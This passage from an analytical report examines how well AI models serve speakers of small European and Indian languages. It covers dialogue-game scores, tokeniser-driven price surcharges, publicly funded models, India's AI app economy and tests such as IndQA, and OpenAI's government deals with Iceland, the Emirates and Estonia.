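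The open-weight models tend to do better in languages with larger footprints. Hakimov and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.78 across the seven open-weight models, though only the two strongest correlations were statistically significant. The amount of text on the public web also predicted these models' performance well (ρ = 0.72). The two commercial models' scores had little correlation with either footprint (−0.13 and −0.02) or amount of text (0.03 and 0.06), and GPT-5.4 scored as well in Maltese as in English.

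The footprint does not account for whether speakers can use another language. Nearly all Irish speakers also speak English, so a company that neglects Irish loses few of them, whatever their income. Under the investment rule, the margin per user is high, but the share of it gained by adapting is tiny. Many Maltese speakers can also switch to English. Fewer Bulgarians can, which may be one reason open-weight models handle Bulgarian so much better than Irish. Another possible explanation is the amount of text available, since two large public collections contain about 35 trillion words of English and fewer than two billion each of Irish and Maltese. The games cannot separate the influence of text from that of wealth, and neither can the website counts that Kazemi and colleagues used.

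A company's home region gave its models only a limited advantage in local languages. Chinese was the best of the 30 languages for two of the three Chinese models, but GPT-5.4 beat both in Chinese by at least 20 points. Mistral-Large-3, from the French company Mistral, did better in eight other languages, including English, Dutch and Ukrainian, than in French. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the results give no sign that buying from a European company gets better service in a European language.

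At least one fault in the test makes the link with money look weaker. All nine models scored between 0 and 5 out of 100 in a tidying game in Spanish and Portuguese, although the two commercial models scored at least 94 in the same game in each of the other 28 languages. Hakimov and colleagues attribute such near-zero results to the program's rules for reading replies, not to the models. A normal result in this game would have raised GPT-5.4's overall Spanish score from 85 to about 92. Spanish and Portuguese have some of the largest footprints in the test, so the fault hides part of whatever advantage large languages have. The paper's examples of text not deciding everything include Serbian scoring above Spanish and Croatian above Portuguese, and the fault casts doubt on both. Even with the fault corrected, GPT-5.4 would still do as well in Estonian and Maltese as in English.

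### Why the commercial models score evenly

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose enough about their training to settle the matter. Their data may be better. Hakimov and colleagues argue that parity cannot come from public web text alone, because the smallest languages have too little of it. The companies may have licensed books and archives, had models write artificial text, or paid people to write and rate answers in those languages. Their models may also be larger and better at applying what they learn in English to other languages. But size alone is not enough, since Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, averaged 40.5 over the 30 languages, while Gemma-4, with 26 billion, averaged 50.3.

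Some of the evenness across languages may come from the test itself. GPT-5.4 scored so close to the maximum in many games that a weakness in one language would hardly show. In one of the map games, it scored 100 in all 30 languages. The scoring also rewards following rules and reaching goals, so a model that writes clumsy Maltese can still win.

The choice of translators could also inflate the commercial models' scores in the smallest languages. GPT-5.2 translated the games from English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the translations. Neither model competed, but later models from the same two companies did, and they may process Maltese produced by earlier models from those companies more easily than other models do. Native speakers checked the translations in six languages, which did not include Irish or Maltese. The choice of translators cannot explain GPT-5.4's 23.6-point lead over the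 best open-weight model in English, where nothing needed translating.

If the evenness is real, it counts against a simple reading of the investment rule. Half a million Maltese speakers cannot bring in enough revenue to cover much separate work, yet two profit-seeking companies serve them better than any of the open-weight developers do. The most plausible explanation is that competence in Maltese is largely a by-product of building one very capable model for everyone, so the companies have little adaptation cost to recover. Hakimov and colleagues conclude instead that equal standing depends on work that markets do not reward, and therefore on public funding. Their results for open-weight models support this better than their results for commercial ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and several open-weight developers have since released stronger models, so the mid-2026 gaps may have changed.

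The by-product may not extend to values. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's skill in a language does not reliably bring alignment with its speakers' values. None of the 14 games tested advice on questions such as whether to turn down a job abroad to look after a parent, so a model could win all of them in Maltese and still give Maltese speakers advice that suits Californians.

### What the same conversation costs

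A model that scores equally well in two languages can still cost more to use in one of them. Companies that sell access to models charge developers by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Its makers typically build its vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a body of text. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens while Maltese words stay in pieces. In Wikipedia articles, the average number of tokens per word, called token fertility, is about 1.4 for English with almost every model and about 3.0 for Maltese.

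The problem predates the current models. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, ran translations of the same sentences through the tokeniser then used for ChatGPT. Languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. The people who faced the highest prices as a result tended to live where they could least afford them. The extra tokens also worsened the results, because the model could take in only 4,096 at once. In one test, most Telugu and Amharic news articles left no room for even one worked example, though adding examples improved the answers in most other languages.

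More text in a language would not fully solve this. When Ahia and colleagues trained new tokenisers on the same content in different scripts, some scripts still needed more tokens than others. The gap is smaller within the EU, where most official languages use the Latin script, but Hakimov and colleagues found a similar pattern for every company whose models they tested. English, German and the large Romance languages take 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese take 2.6 to 3.1.

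Fertility overstates the difference in price, however, because languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. Finnish often uses one word where English uses several. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that speakers of Finnish, Maltese or Estonian pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task, but running all their games with GPT-5.4 cost $24.70 in English, $30.20 in Finnish, $31.10 in Estonian and $33.10 in Maltese, a surcharge of 22% to 34%. Fertility also doesn't account for the highest bills. Latvian and Lithuanian have similar fertility, but GPT-5.4 cost $32.10 in Latvian and $53.60 in Lithuanian, so the length of the replies and the number of turns must also have differed.

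Irish is the worst case. The median model cost 2.2 times as much in Irish as in English and achieved 58% of its English score, so a dollar bought about a quarter as much performance. GPT-5.4 kept 92% of its English score in Irish but also cost 2.2 times as much, so a dollar bought 42% as much performance as in English. In Maltese, GPT-5.4 matched its English score, but a dollar still bought only three-quarters as much performance.

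Across all nine models and the 29 languages other than English, the median language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. Gemma-4 was an exception, giving better value in twelve languages than in English. Its best value was in Portuguese and Spanish, the two languages with the faulty game, and Hakimov and colleagues warn that a model also looks cheap if it breaks off a game early.

The contract determines who pays the surcharge. An Irish ministry that builds an advice service on a commercial model pays it directly. A monthly subscriber is not charged for it, but the company spends more to serve her than to serve an English speaker who writes as much. The company therefore earns a lower yearly margin on her, which makes her language a little less attractive under the investment rule even before anyone considers adapting the model to it.

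A developer can avoid much of the problem through the design of the tokeniser. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team repeatedly adjusted the mix of text used to build the tokeniser until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 chosen languages, including Latvian, Estonian and Polish. Irish and Maltese were not among the 17. Even work meant to help the smallest languages can easily leave them out. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) covers 21 of the EU's official languages and omits Croatian, Irish and Maltese because its training data contained too little of them.

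### What public money has bought

Hakimov and colleagues did not have the time or budget to include EU-funded models. Including them would have been the most direct test of public funding. Most of the evidence on these models comes from their makers, who compare them with open-weight models of similar size.

EuroLLM, a project of universities and companies from several countries, covers all 24 official languages and 11 others. In the benchmarks that *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports for the official languages, the project's largest model matches good open-weight models in translation but not in general knowledge. It scored 83.9 on one translation test, against 84.0 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 82.2 for a similar-sized Qwen model from China. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, it scored 65.6, against 75.8 for Gemma, 80.6 for Qwen and 61.7 for Switzerland's much larger Apertus-70B.

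A model that covers many languages may not treat them equally. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, about half of EuroLLM's training data is in English, and another 27% is in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. All the smaller European languages together make up 9%. For TildeOpen, they repeated the text of small languages up to two and a half times and gave every language equal weight at the beginning and end of training. Repetition can only partly close the gap, because they had 397 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian, 0.5 billion of Maltese and 0.3 billion of Irish.

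Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three in EuroLLM's and almost ten in Latvian from Google's older Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen made just over half as many errors as EuroLLM. The sample was small, with two editors per language and a few thousand words from each model. On tests of knowledge, TildeOpen did no better than other European models on translated American questions, but it beat them on national school exams in the original languages. Gemma 2 beat it on both. Treating languages equally in training seems to improve grammar more readily than knowledge.

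The price of these models is hard to state because much of the support came as time on public supercomputers. *EuroLLM-22B* lists European and Portuguese grants and three awards of computing time, but no total in euros. TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time on a machine in Finland. OpenEuroLLM, a larger project with 20 partners, has a budget of €37.4 million, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. The project also announced a further grant of more than 10 million processor hours (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). By March 2026 it had published small reference models and a collection of artificial training text. OpenEuroLLM (2026) justified the artificial text by arguing that collecting real text could not make up for the scarcity in many languages.

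In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The competition asked for more than 400 billion parameters, about 18 times the size of EuroLLM's largest model. According to Domyn (2026), the prize is up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the Union's shared supercomputer network. Mistral's results in the games suggest, however, that a larger model may not solve the problem.

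The Charter does bind the Commission, whose translators have taken a cheaper approach. In July 2026 they released a version of Mixtral, an older open-weight model from Mistral, further trained on the Union's archive of professional translations. The trade publication Slator reports that it outperformed the original on EU texts in every language tested and already powers the Commission's summarising service. The small official languages have such an archive because the Union is legally required to pay for translation, and their markets would never have produced one. But the archive consists of laws and administrative documents, which contain little about how people in Malta or Latvia bring up children or treat their parents. The translators also published a knowledge test, translated by people without AI drafts, and its first version covers 16 of the 24 languages.

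None of this work was designed to match a population's values, and some of the methods may make a match less likely. EuroLLM's developers had American and Chinese open-weight models, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, write many of the example answers for post-training, and used another model to pick the best. English makes up 60% of the examples. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage largely sets a model's values, so many of the value judgements in a model that European taxpayers funded may come from abroad. *EuroLLM-22B* reports tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and translation, but none of values.

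Tilde's developers did make one choice that bears directly on values. To keep out Russian state propaganda, they blocked websites that European authorities had banned. They then sorted the remaining Russian text by topic and removed clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues defend this by citing a network of sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence AI models. But filtering by topic doesn't separate propaganda from dissent, so it probably also removed what Russian-speaking opponents of the war, including some who live in Latvia, had written on the same subjects.

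## India's many users and small revenue

India is the closest real case to population B in the invented example, where a hundred million people use AI but each brings in little money. The data company Sensor Tower estimates in *State of India Mobile App Market 2026* (2026) that Indians downloaded generative AI apps 601.5 million times in 2025 and spent $48.4 million in them. *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (Das Gupta, 2026) gives the company's worldwide totals as 3.8 billion downloads, 48 billion hours of use and $5 billion in revenue. Subtracting India from those totals gives the comparison below.

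| Generative AI apps, 2025 | India | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 0.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Hours of use | 6 billion | 42 billion |
| Revenue | $48 million | $4.95 billion |
| Revenue per download | 8 cents | $1.55 |
| Revenue per hour of use | 0.8 cents | 11.8 cents |

A download outside India brought in about 19 times as much revenue as one in India. The gap may have widened since. In July 2026, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that India accounted for 20% of AI app downloads. If India's share of revenue was still about 1%, the ratio would be (99 ÷ 80) ÷ (1 ÷ 20), or about 25.

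Revenue per hour may matter more to a developer than revenue per download, because the cost of running a model rises with use. Companies do not publish what an hour of chatting costs them, but if it is more than the 0.8 cents that hour brings in, they lose money on the average Indian user, and under the investment rule extra users only add to the loss.

Sensor Tower's figures count only purchases made through Apple's and Google's app stores, before the stores take their cut. They leave out a good deal of income, including advertising, payments on a company's own website and the fees that businesses pay to build on a model. Punjabi Jagran reports that foreign companies earn ₹1,000 crore (roughly $100 million) from AI in India, and that 100 million Indians use AI. If that is a year's income, it comes to about a dollar per user, the same figure assumed for B, though B's dollar was what remained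 after running costs.

Indians spend little on apps of any kind. In 2025 they spent just over $1 billion on 25.5 billion downloads, or 4 cents per download, which is half what AI apps earned. Americans spent nearly $60 billion on about half as many downloads, more than a hundred times as much per download (Business Standard, 2026). So willingness to pay for AI is not unusually low in India, and it is growing. Revenue from generative AI apps rose 242% in 2025, slightly faster than downloads. In the second quarter of 2026, spending across all apps in India reached a record $345 million, up 35% from a year earlier (Business Standard, *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2*, 2026). ChatGPT was by then among the country's top three apps by revenue.

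The number of AI users in India has grown faster than estimates of what they will pay. Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put India's weekly ChatGPT users at 100 million, second to the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that India was first by November, and that Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said the number of users had doubled since January. He gave no new total and no count of subscribers, and described turning users into subscribers as the company's challenge.

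### Why companies gave their products away

A company can reasonably invest in India because of what it expects to earn there later. ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan with higher limits than the free version, cost about $54 a year when OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025. In the invented example, an adaptation costs $3 million and raises income by 2%. At Go's price, and ignoring running costs, it would pay for itself in a year if 2.8 million people subscribed, fewer than 3% of the users OpenAI reported in February. The decision therefore depends on a small difference in how many people eventually pay, which nobody could know in 2025.

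Paid subscriptions in India more than doubled in the first month of ChatGPT Go, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*. But OpenAI soon gave up that income by making the plan free for a year to everyone in India who signed up from 4 November 2025.

Competition is the most likely reason. In July the AI search company Perplexity offered a year of its $200 plan free to the 360 million customers of the telecoms company Airtel. In November Google began giving 18 months of its $400 plan to the 500 million customers of Airtel's larger rival, Reliance Jio. A user who gets used to one assistant may stay with it after the free period ends, so a company that kept charging in 2025 risked losing customers it would want in 2027.

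Khaleej Times' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) reports figures Sensor Tower compiled for Reuters in December 2025. ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, more than twice its number in the United States and 607% more than a year before. Most of that year had passed before the free plan began, so the offer cannot account for all of the growth. Google's figure is a better guide to the effect of a free offer because it starts from the launch of the Jio offer. Daily users of its assistant, Gemini, rose by 15% to 17 million in about a month, a modest increase for an offer worth $400. ChatGPT's users also used it more regularly. In November, 46% of its monthly users in India opened it on a given day, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini.

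Perplexity's offer was the first to end. Its downloads then fell sharply, but use held up and revenue rose, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). This is consistent with free access creating paying customers, although Perplexity started from a low base.

The first free ChatGPT Go years began to end on 4 November 2026, and subscribers who do not cancel pay ₹399 a month (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). Some who tried to cancel were offered a discount to ₹99 a month, which could appear after a user complained about the price and named Gemini as the alternative (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). If everyone paid ₹99, the adaptation in the example would need about 11 million subscribers instead of 2.8 million. Google's first free subscriptions last until about May 2027,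 so for now OpenAI is charging for something people may be able to get free from Google.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements to Indian users of the free version and ChatGPT Go (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). Advertising gives it a second source of income and can make users worth serving even if they never subscribe. OpenAI says the advertisements will not appear beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so it will earn no advertising income from some of the conversations where values matter most.

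### Whether the companies wanted Indian data

Five analysts told Reuters that the free plans were a way to collect training data. Indians often mix languages in one sentence and use dialects that rarely appear on the web. One analyst, Sagar Vishnoi, said the plans would fill gaps in what companies know about how people in the region behave. The terms of the ChatGPT Go offer are consistent with this, since they let OpenAI use conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out.

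The opt-out probably doesn't reduce the value of the data by much, because many people won't make the effort to use it. Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad who used the free plans for three hours a day, did opt out because he worried about data harvesting. He was also interested in the offer because he kept reaching the limits of the ordinary free version. For people like him, the offer brought OpenAI longer use from existing users, so its effect on the data was smaller than its effect on downloads suggests.

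None of the three companies answered Reuters' questions, and OpenAI's public explanation was that it wanted to help more people in India use its tools. The companies' later actions fit a commercial motive at least as well as a data motive. OpenAI set the plans to renew at full price, added advertising and prepared announcements about India's instant-payment system. It also paid experts to write another kind of Indian data, which would have been unnecessary if ordinary conversations supplied everything it needed.

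Conversations are a better source for language than for values. A developer can learn from a million Hindi chats how users phrase requests, but not which of two pieces of advice they would have preferred, unless users rate the replies or the developer infers a preference from what they write next. Developers have to look elsewhere for preference data that contrasts different values, which Bhatia and colleagues found necessary to shift a model's values.

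### What developers' demand pays for

Some of the strongest demand in India comes from programmers, and it doesn't show up in app-store figures. When Anthropic announced its expansion to India in October 2025, the country ranked second in consumer use of its model Claude, and the company pointed to India's export-focused software industry as a source of growth. Four months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Indian revenue was running at twice the October rate and that nearly half of Claude's use in India was for computing and mathematical tasks. The consultancy Cognizant was giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide. Emergent, whose product builds software from users' descriptions, had reached $25 million in annual recurring revenue in under five months, more than half of what all Indians spent in AI apps in 2025.

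OpenAI has a similar user base in India. According to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), India is among the company's top five countries for developers building on its models, and Indian users ask nearly three times as many coding questions as the global median. India also has more of OpenAI's student users than any other country. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally*, reports more than 100,000 university licences at institutions including IIM Ahmedabad and AIIMS New Delhi.

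Revenue of this sort gives a company good reason to open an office in Bengaluru but little reason to fit its model to Indian values. A programmer in Hyderabad writing software for a bank in Ohio needs a model that knows the programming language and the bank's requirements. In the terms of the investment rule, the company's margin on her is high, but almost none of it depends on adapting the model, much as with an Irish speaker who is content to use English.

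Consumers are the users who need better-fitting advice. OpenAI classifies nearly two-thirds of consumer messages in India as unrelated to work, and a little over 35% of those as requests for practical guidance. These figures imply that guidance outside work makes up between a fifth and a quarter of all consumer messages in India. Much of it concerns studying or everyday tasks, but the category would probably also include questions about ageing parents.

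Language will matter more for the next users. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, quotes Singh as saying that most of India does not use English as its main language and that OpenAI is therefore concentrating on Hindi and regional languages. Singh also mentioned voice and products for cheap Android phones. In OpenAI's February figures, voice was the only tool it measured that Indians used less than the global median. By October the company was building Hindi voices, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). English speakers signed up first and cost little to serve, so OpenAI has more reason to pay for adaptation as fewer of them are left to sign up.

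### How IndQA tests knowledge of India

OpenAI's most substantial published work on Indian culture is a test called IndQA. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover subjects from food and architecture to religion, law and ethics. The 261 experts who wrote them come from across India and include journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu screenwriter. The experts wrote directly in these languages, so the test avoids the translated American material that makes up many multilingual tests.

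Each question comes with an ideal answer and a list of criteria that an answer should meet, including things it should avoid. The expert gives every criterion a number of points according to its importance, and another model checks which ones the answer meets:

score = points for criteria met ÷ total points available.

Suppose an expert wrote a question about a daughter who has a job offer abroad and an ailing father at home. She might give five points for recognising the daughter's duty, three for asking whether a sibling lives nearby and two for not opening with a care home. An answer that met all but the sibling criterion would score 7 out of 10. The method could therefore measure value alignment as well as knowledge if experts wrote values into the criteria. OpenAI presents IndQA as a test of knowledge and reasoning about culture, so a high score is mainly evidence of that knowledge and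 reasoning.

The scores are hard to interpret because of how OpenAI chose the questions. It tested each draft question on its strongest models at the time, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only the questions that most of them failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room to measure progress, but a low score does not measure how often a model fails Indian users. If a model answered 80% of the experts' drafts well and OpenAI discarded those, the model's score would come entirely from the harder questions that remained.

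The filter also makes comparisons between companies less reliable. It removed questions that OpenAI's models could answer but kept any that only a rival's could, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may put all of its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has its own questions. It recommends using the test to track one family of models over time, and reports that its own models have improved significantly but still have much room to improve.

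The selection of questions complicates even that use. Every question was chosen partly because GPT-4o did badly on it, but GPT-5's answers affected the choice of only some. The test therefore somewhat exaggerates GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o. Chance adds to the effect, because a model's answers vary between attempts and some questions stayed in because a model happened to fail one it could often answer. Comparisons between models released after the selection, such as GPT-5.4 and its successors, are affected least.

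### What Anthropic changed in training

In about August 2025 Anthropic also began a company-wide effort to collect better and more representative training data in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. By February 2026 the company said its models had improved as a result, but acknowledged that AI models still perform better in English. Its announcement gave no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

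The company then commissioned tests from Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys the public about AI. The tests cover practical tasks in subjects such as farming and law. Two Indian nonprofits supply the expertise: Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts. Anthropic said it intended to publish the tests for others to use. If it does, the spillover described earlier will benefit India, because local developers will get free tests that they might not have been able to afford.

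Adalat AI shows why a company might want such tests. It runs a WhatsApp helpline, built on Claude, that gives people updates on their court cases and answers questions about legal documents in Indian languages. India has 50 million pending cases, and without the helpline a litigant may have to visit the court repeatedly for an update. An error could cause someone to miss a hearing, so Adalat AI has a reason to check how well the model performs in Marathi or Tamil. Its contract therefore gives the developer a financial reason to adapt the model. Individual subscribers do not provide that incentive because they cannot easily test a model before they pay.

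But farming and law are mostly matters of fact. A model could explain land-inheritance law correctly in Tamil and still give poor advice to a woman deciding whether to claim her share against her brothers' wishes. *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives reason to expect this, because models prompted in English to answer as an Indian person still matched Americans' opinions better than Indians'. Those models predate most of this work, but neither company has reported whether its newer ones fit Indian values more closely.

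### Whose India the models learn

People in a country as large as India do not share a single set of values, so which Indians supply the data matters as much as how much data there is. People aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of ChatGPT messages in India. A developer that used those conversations to learn what advice Indians want about caring for their parents would learn mainly from young adults. An assistant trained on this data might satisfy most of its current users but give advice that their parents' generation would reject.

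Men also supply more of the data than women do, though estimates differ on how much more. Sensor Tower puts men at roughly 70% to 80% of India's generative AI app users. OpenAI, which guesses sex from first names, finds that a little under 60% of its Indian users have typically masculine names and that the gap is closing. The two estimates cover different apps and use different methods. Users with typically feminine names are more likely to seek practical guidance, where values matter, while those with typically masculine names are more likely to seek information or technical help.

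OpenAI's account of its Indian users covers age, likely sex and the subjects they ask about, but not caste, religion, income or first language, the divisions along which Indians might disagree most about marriage, food or family duty. Hiring experts can partly correct for this, and those who wrote IndQA include a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity. But if an expert writes the criteria for a question about marriage between castes, a model that reflects her judgement will score well even if most Indians, or most members of the lower caste involved, would disagree with her.

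A test like IndQA would also miss caste or religious prejudice in a model that answers questions about Indian customs well. To find such bias, a tester has to repeat a request many times, changing only a detail that signals caste or faith. For example, the tester could request reference letters for two job applicants with identical records, one with a surname common among Brahmins and the other with one common among Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order. A consistent difference between the letters would be evidence of bias. Better knowledge of India could make this bias worse, because a model can treat the surnames differently by caste only if it associates them with caste.

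Language is the easiest omission to measure. IndQA and Anthropic's training effort each cover ten of India's 22 official languages, and nine appear on both lists. IndQA's tenth is Odia and Anthropic's is Urdu. IndQA therefore omits the first language of many Indian Muslims, which has more speakers than Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi. Neither covers the other eleven: Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi.

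Some of these languages are large by European standards. Maithili has more than 13 million speakers, about 25 times as many as Maltese. Despite Maltese having so few speakers, GPT-5.4 played the European games as well in Maltese as in English, so current models may be fairly good at Maithili without special effort. But Maltese has the European Union's archive of professional translations, and researchers testing the Union's official languages have a reason to include it. Maithili speakers are less likely to find out how well a model works in their language before they rely on it.

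### Where public money fits

The Indian government supports domestic models through its IndiaAI Mission, including those of the start-up Sarvam and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. This support is the outside funding in the investment rule, and India needs relatively little of it per user because the fixed cost is spread over so many users.

A start-up that trains a model for Indian languages has to find paying customers while OpenAI and Google offer free products, and the people most able to pay are often comfortable in English. As in Waldfogel's fruit market, a local service that loses its bilingual users may no longer be able to serve people who speak only Maithili or Santali. A grant can keep the service running, but it then has to cover the lost revenue as well as the cost of adaptation.

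The government has pursued both routes at once. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI's work in India includes a collaboration with the IndiaAI Mission, as well as training programmes meant to spread AI use beyond the largest cities. Foreign companies already have good commercial reasons to improve their models' Hindi. Public money would therefore probably make more difference if it paid for work on the eleven languages that both companies' lists omit, or for preference data from the older, poorer and rural Indians whom usage records underrepresent.

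## Deals between governments and laboratories in the Emirates, Iceland and Estonia

A government that wants AI to fit its people better can also make a deal directly with a laboratory, as Iceland, the United Arab Emirates and Estonia have each done with OpenAI. Iceland has about 400,000 people and Estonia about 1.4 million, so both resemble population C in the invented example, whose members could pay well but were too few to cover the cost of adapting a model. The Emirates has about 11 million residents, but only about a million are citizens. Each country had something to offer OpenAI besides subscriptions.

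| | Iceland, 2023 | Emirates, 2025–26 | Estonia, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the country offered | Volunteers' feedback in Icelandic | Investment, a data-centre site, large contracts | Nearly 20,000 students, a curriculum and teaching methods |
| What it received or expects | Better Icelandic in GPT-4 | A ChatGPT tuned for government use, and other government tools | A ChatGPT localised for students |
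| Who chose the values | OpenAI, with volunteers judging language and culture | The government, within OpenAI's limits | The school programme, within OpenAI's limits |

### Iceland's volunteers

Most Icelanders speak English well, so a company that neglects Icelandic loses few customers, as with Irish. In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, led a delegation to OpenAI to ask for help keeping the language usable with new technology. Miðeind, a language-technology company in Reykjavik, then organised about 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

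OpenAI said at the time that the model produced four answers to a prompt, and a volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer, which OpenAI used in post-training. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI said the new method could show results with as few as 100 examples. Adaptation cost less because the volunteers worked for free and OpenAI needed much less of their time.

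Iceland lacked customers for an AI laboratory, and the volunteers' work made up for that. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) instead presents Iceland as an example of a country that trades high-quality data for access because it lacks capital, but Iceland is among the richest countries in the world per head.

According to its technical report, GPT-4 scored 76.5% in Icelandic on a machine-translated test of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% in Latvian, another small European language, and 85.5% in English. The lower Icelandic score does not show that the project failed, because the test did not measure grammar or knowledge of Iceland, which the volunteers were trying to improve, and the tested version may not have included all their feedback.

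The Icelandic project probably did little for value alignment, because volunteers who correct case endings aren't choosing between answers that express different values. The forty volunteers are also unlikely to be typical of the country, since they cared enough about the language to volunteer.

Iceland has since worked with another laboratory, Anthropic, which announced a pilot with the country's education ministry in November 2025 that gives hundreds of teachers access to Claude. It is less clear how well current models handle Icelandic, because Hakimov and colleagues did not include it in the dialogue games they ran in 30 languages. GPT-5.4 did as well in Estonian and Maltese as in English in those games, so its Icelandic may be good too. If so, a new group of volunteers would achieve more by comparing answers that differ in values than by correcting grammar.

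### What OpenAI offers governments

In May 2025, OpenAI turned such arrangements into a standard offer called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). It would help build data centres in a partner country and provide citizens there with a ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture". In return, the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre construction programme. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 initiatives under this label. About half involved Stargate, and six concerned only education.

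These deals are a form of sovereign AI, government-backed work to gain national control over computing power, models or data. The control is partial, because a government can have ChatGPT adapted and keep its data inside the country but cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. Meinhardt and colleagues report OpenAI's argument that independence is not feasible for most countries and that they should aim for access to well-adapted models instead.

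OpenAI describes the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Yet Stargate's first major foreign partner was the Emirates, which Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes as "not free". OpenAI responds that partnerships can help such governments become more liberal.

### The ChatGPT planned for the Emirates

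In February 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT tuned to the Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content.

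An unnamed person who worked on the project told Semafor that the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This account of what the Emirates wanted doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

It is also unclear whether the government ever received the tuned version. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, but the state news agency's text, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, does not mention the tuned version. One agreement gives OpenAI's models to the national oil company, ADNOC, for its operations, and another gives them to the sovereign investor Mubadala for analysing investments. A third runs for five years and aims to spread the models through government, business and education. Under the fourth, AI systems check applications for permits and certificates against machine-readable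 regulations, while officials make the final decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot is already running on food imports.

*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites an Abu Dhabi official as saying that the partnership began early in 2026, around the time of Semafor's report. The permit system may have grown out of the same project or may be separate. Tuning a model to follow a political line would matter little for checking a shipment of frozen chicken, but could matter a great deal if the five-year agreement brings a tuned chatbot into schools.

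The Emirates' main advantage over other small states is capital. In October 2025 MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares from existing shareholders at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. That money did not go to OpenAI, but by February Altman was seeking a further $50 billion for the company, and Albergotti thought Emirati money might prove crucial. If Abu Dhabi supplied $1 billion, the hypothetical $3 million adaptation would cost 0.3% of that. An investor gets shares in return, so this is not payment for an adaptation, and there is no evidence that the investment came with conditions. But it gives OpenAI a reason to keep a client happy regardless of how many people speak its dialect. Egypt has about ten times as many people as the Emirates but cannot offer capital on that scale.

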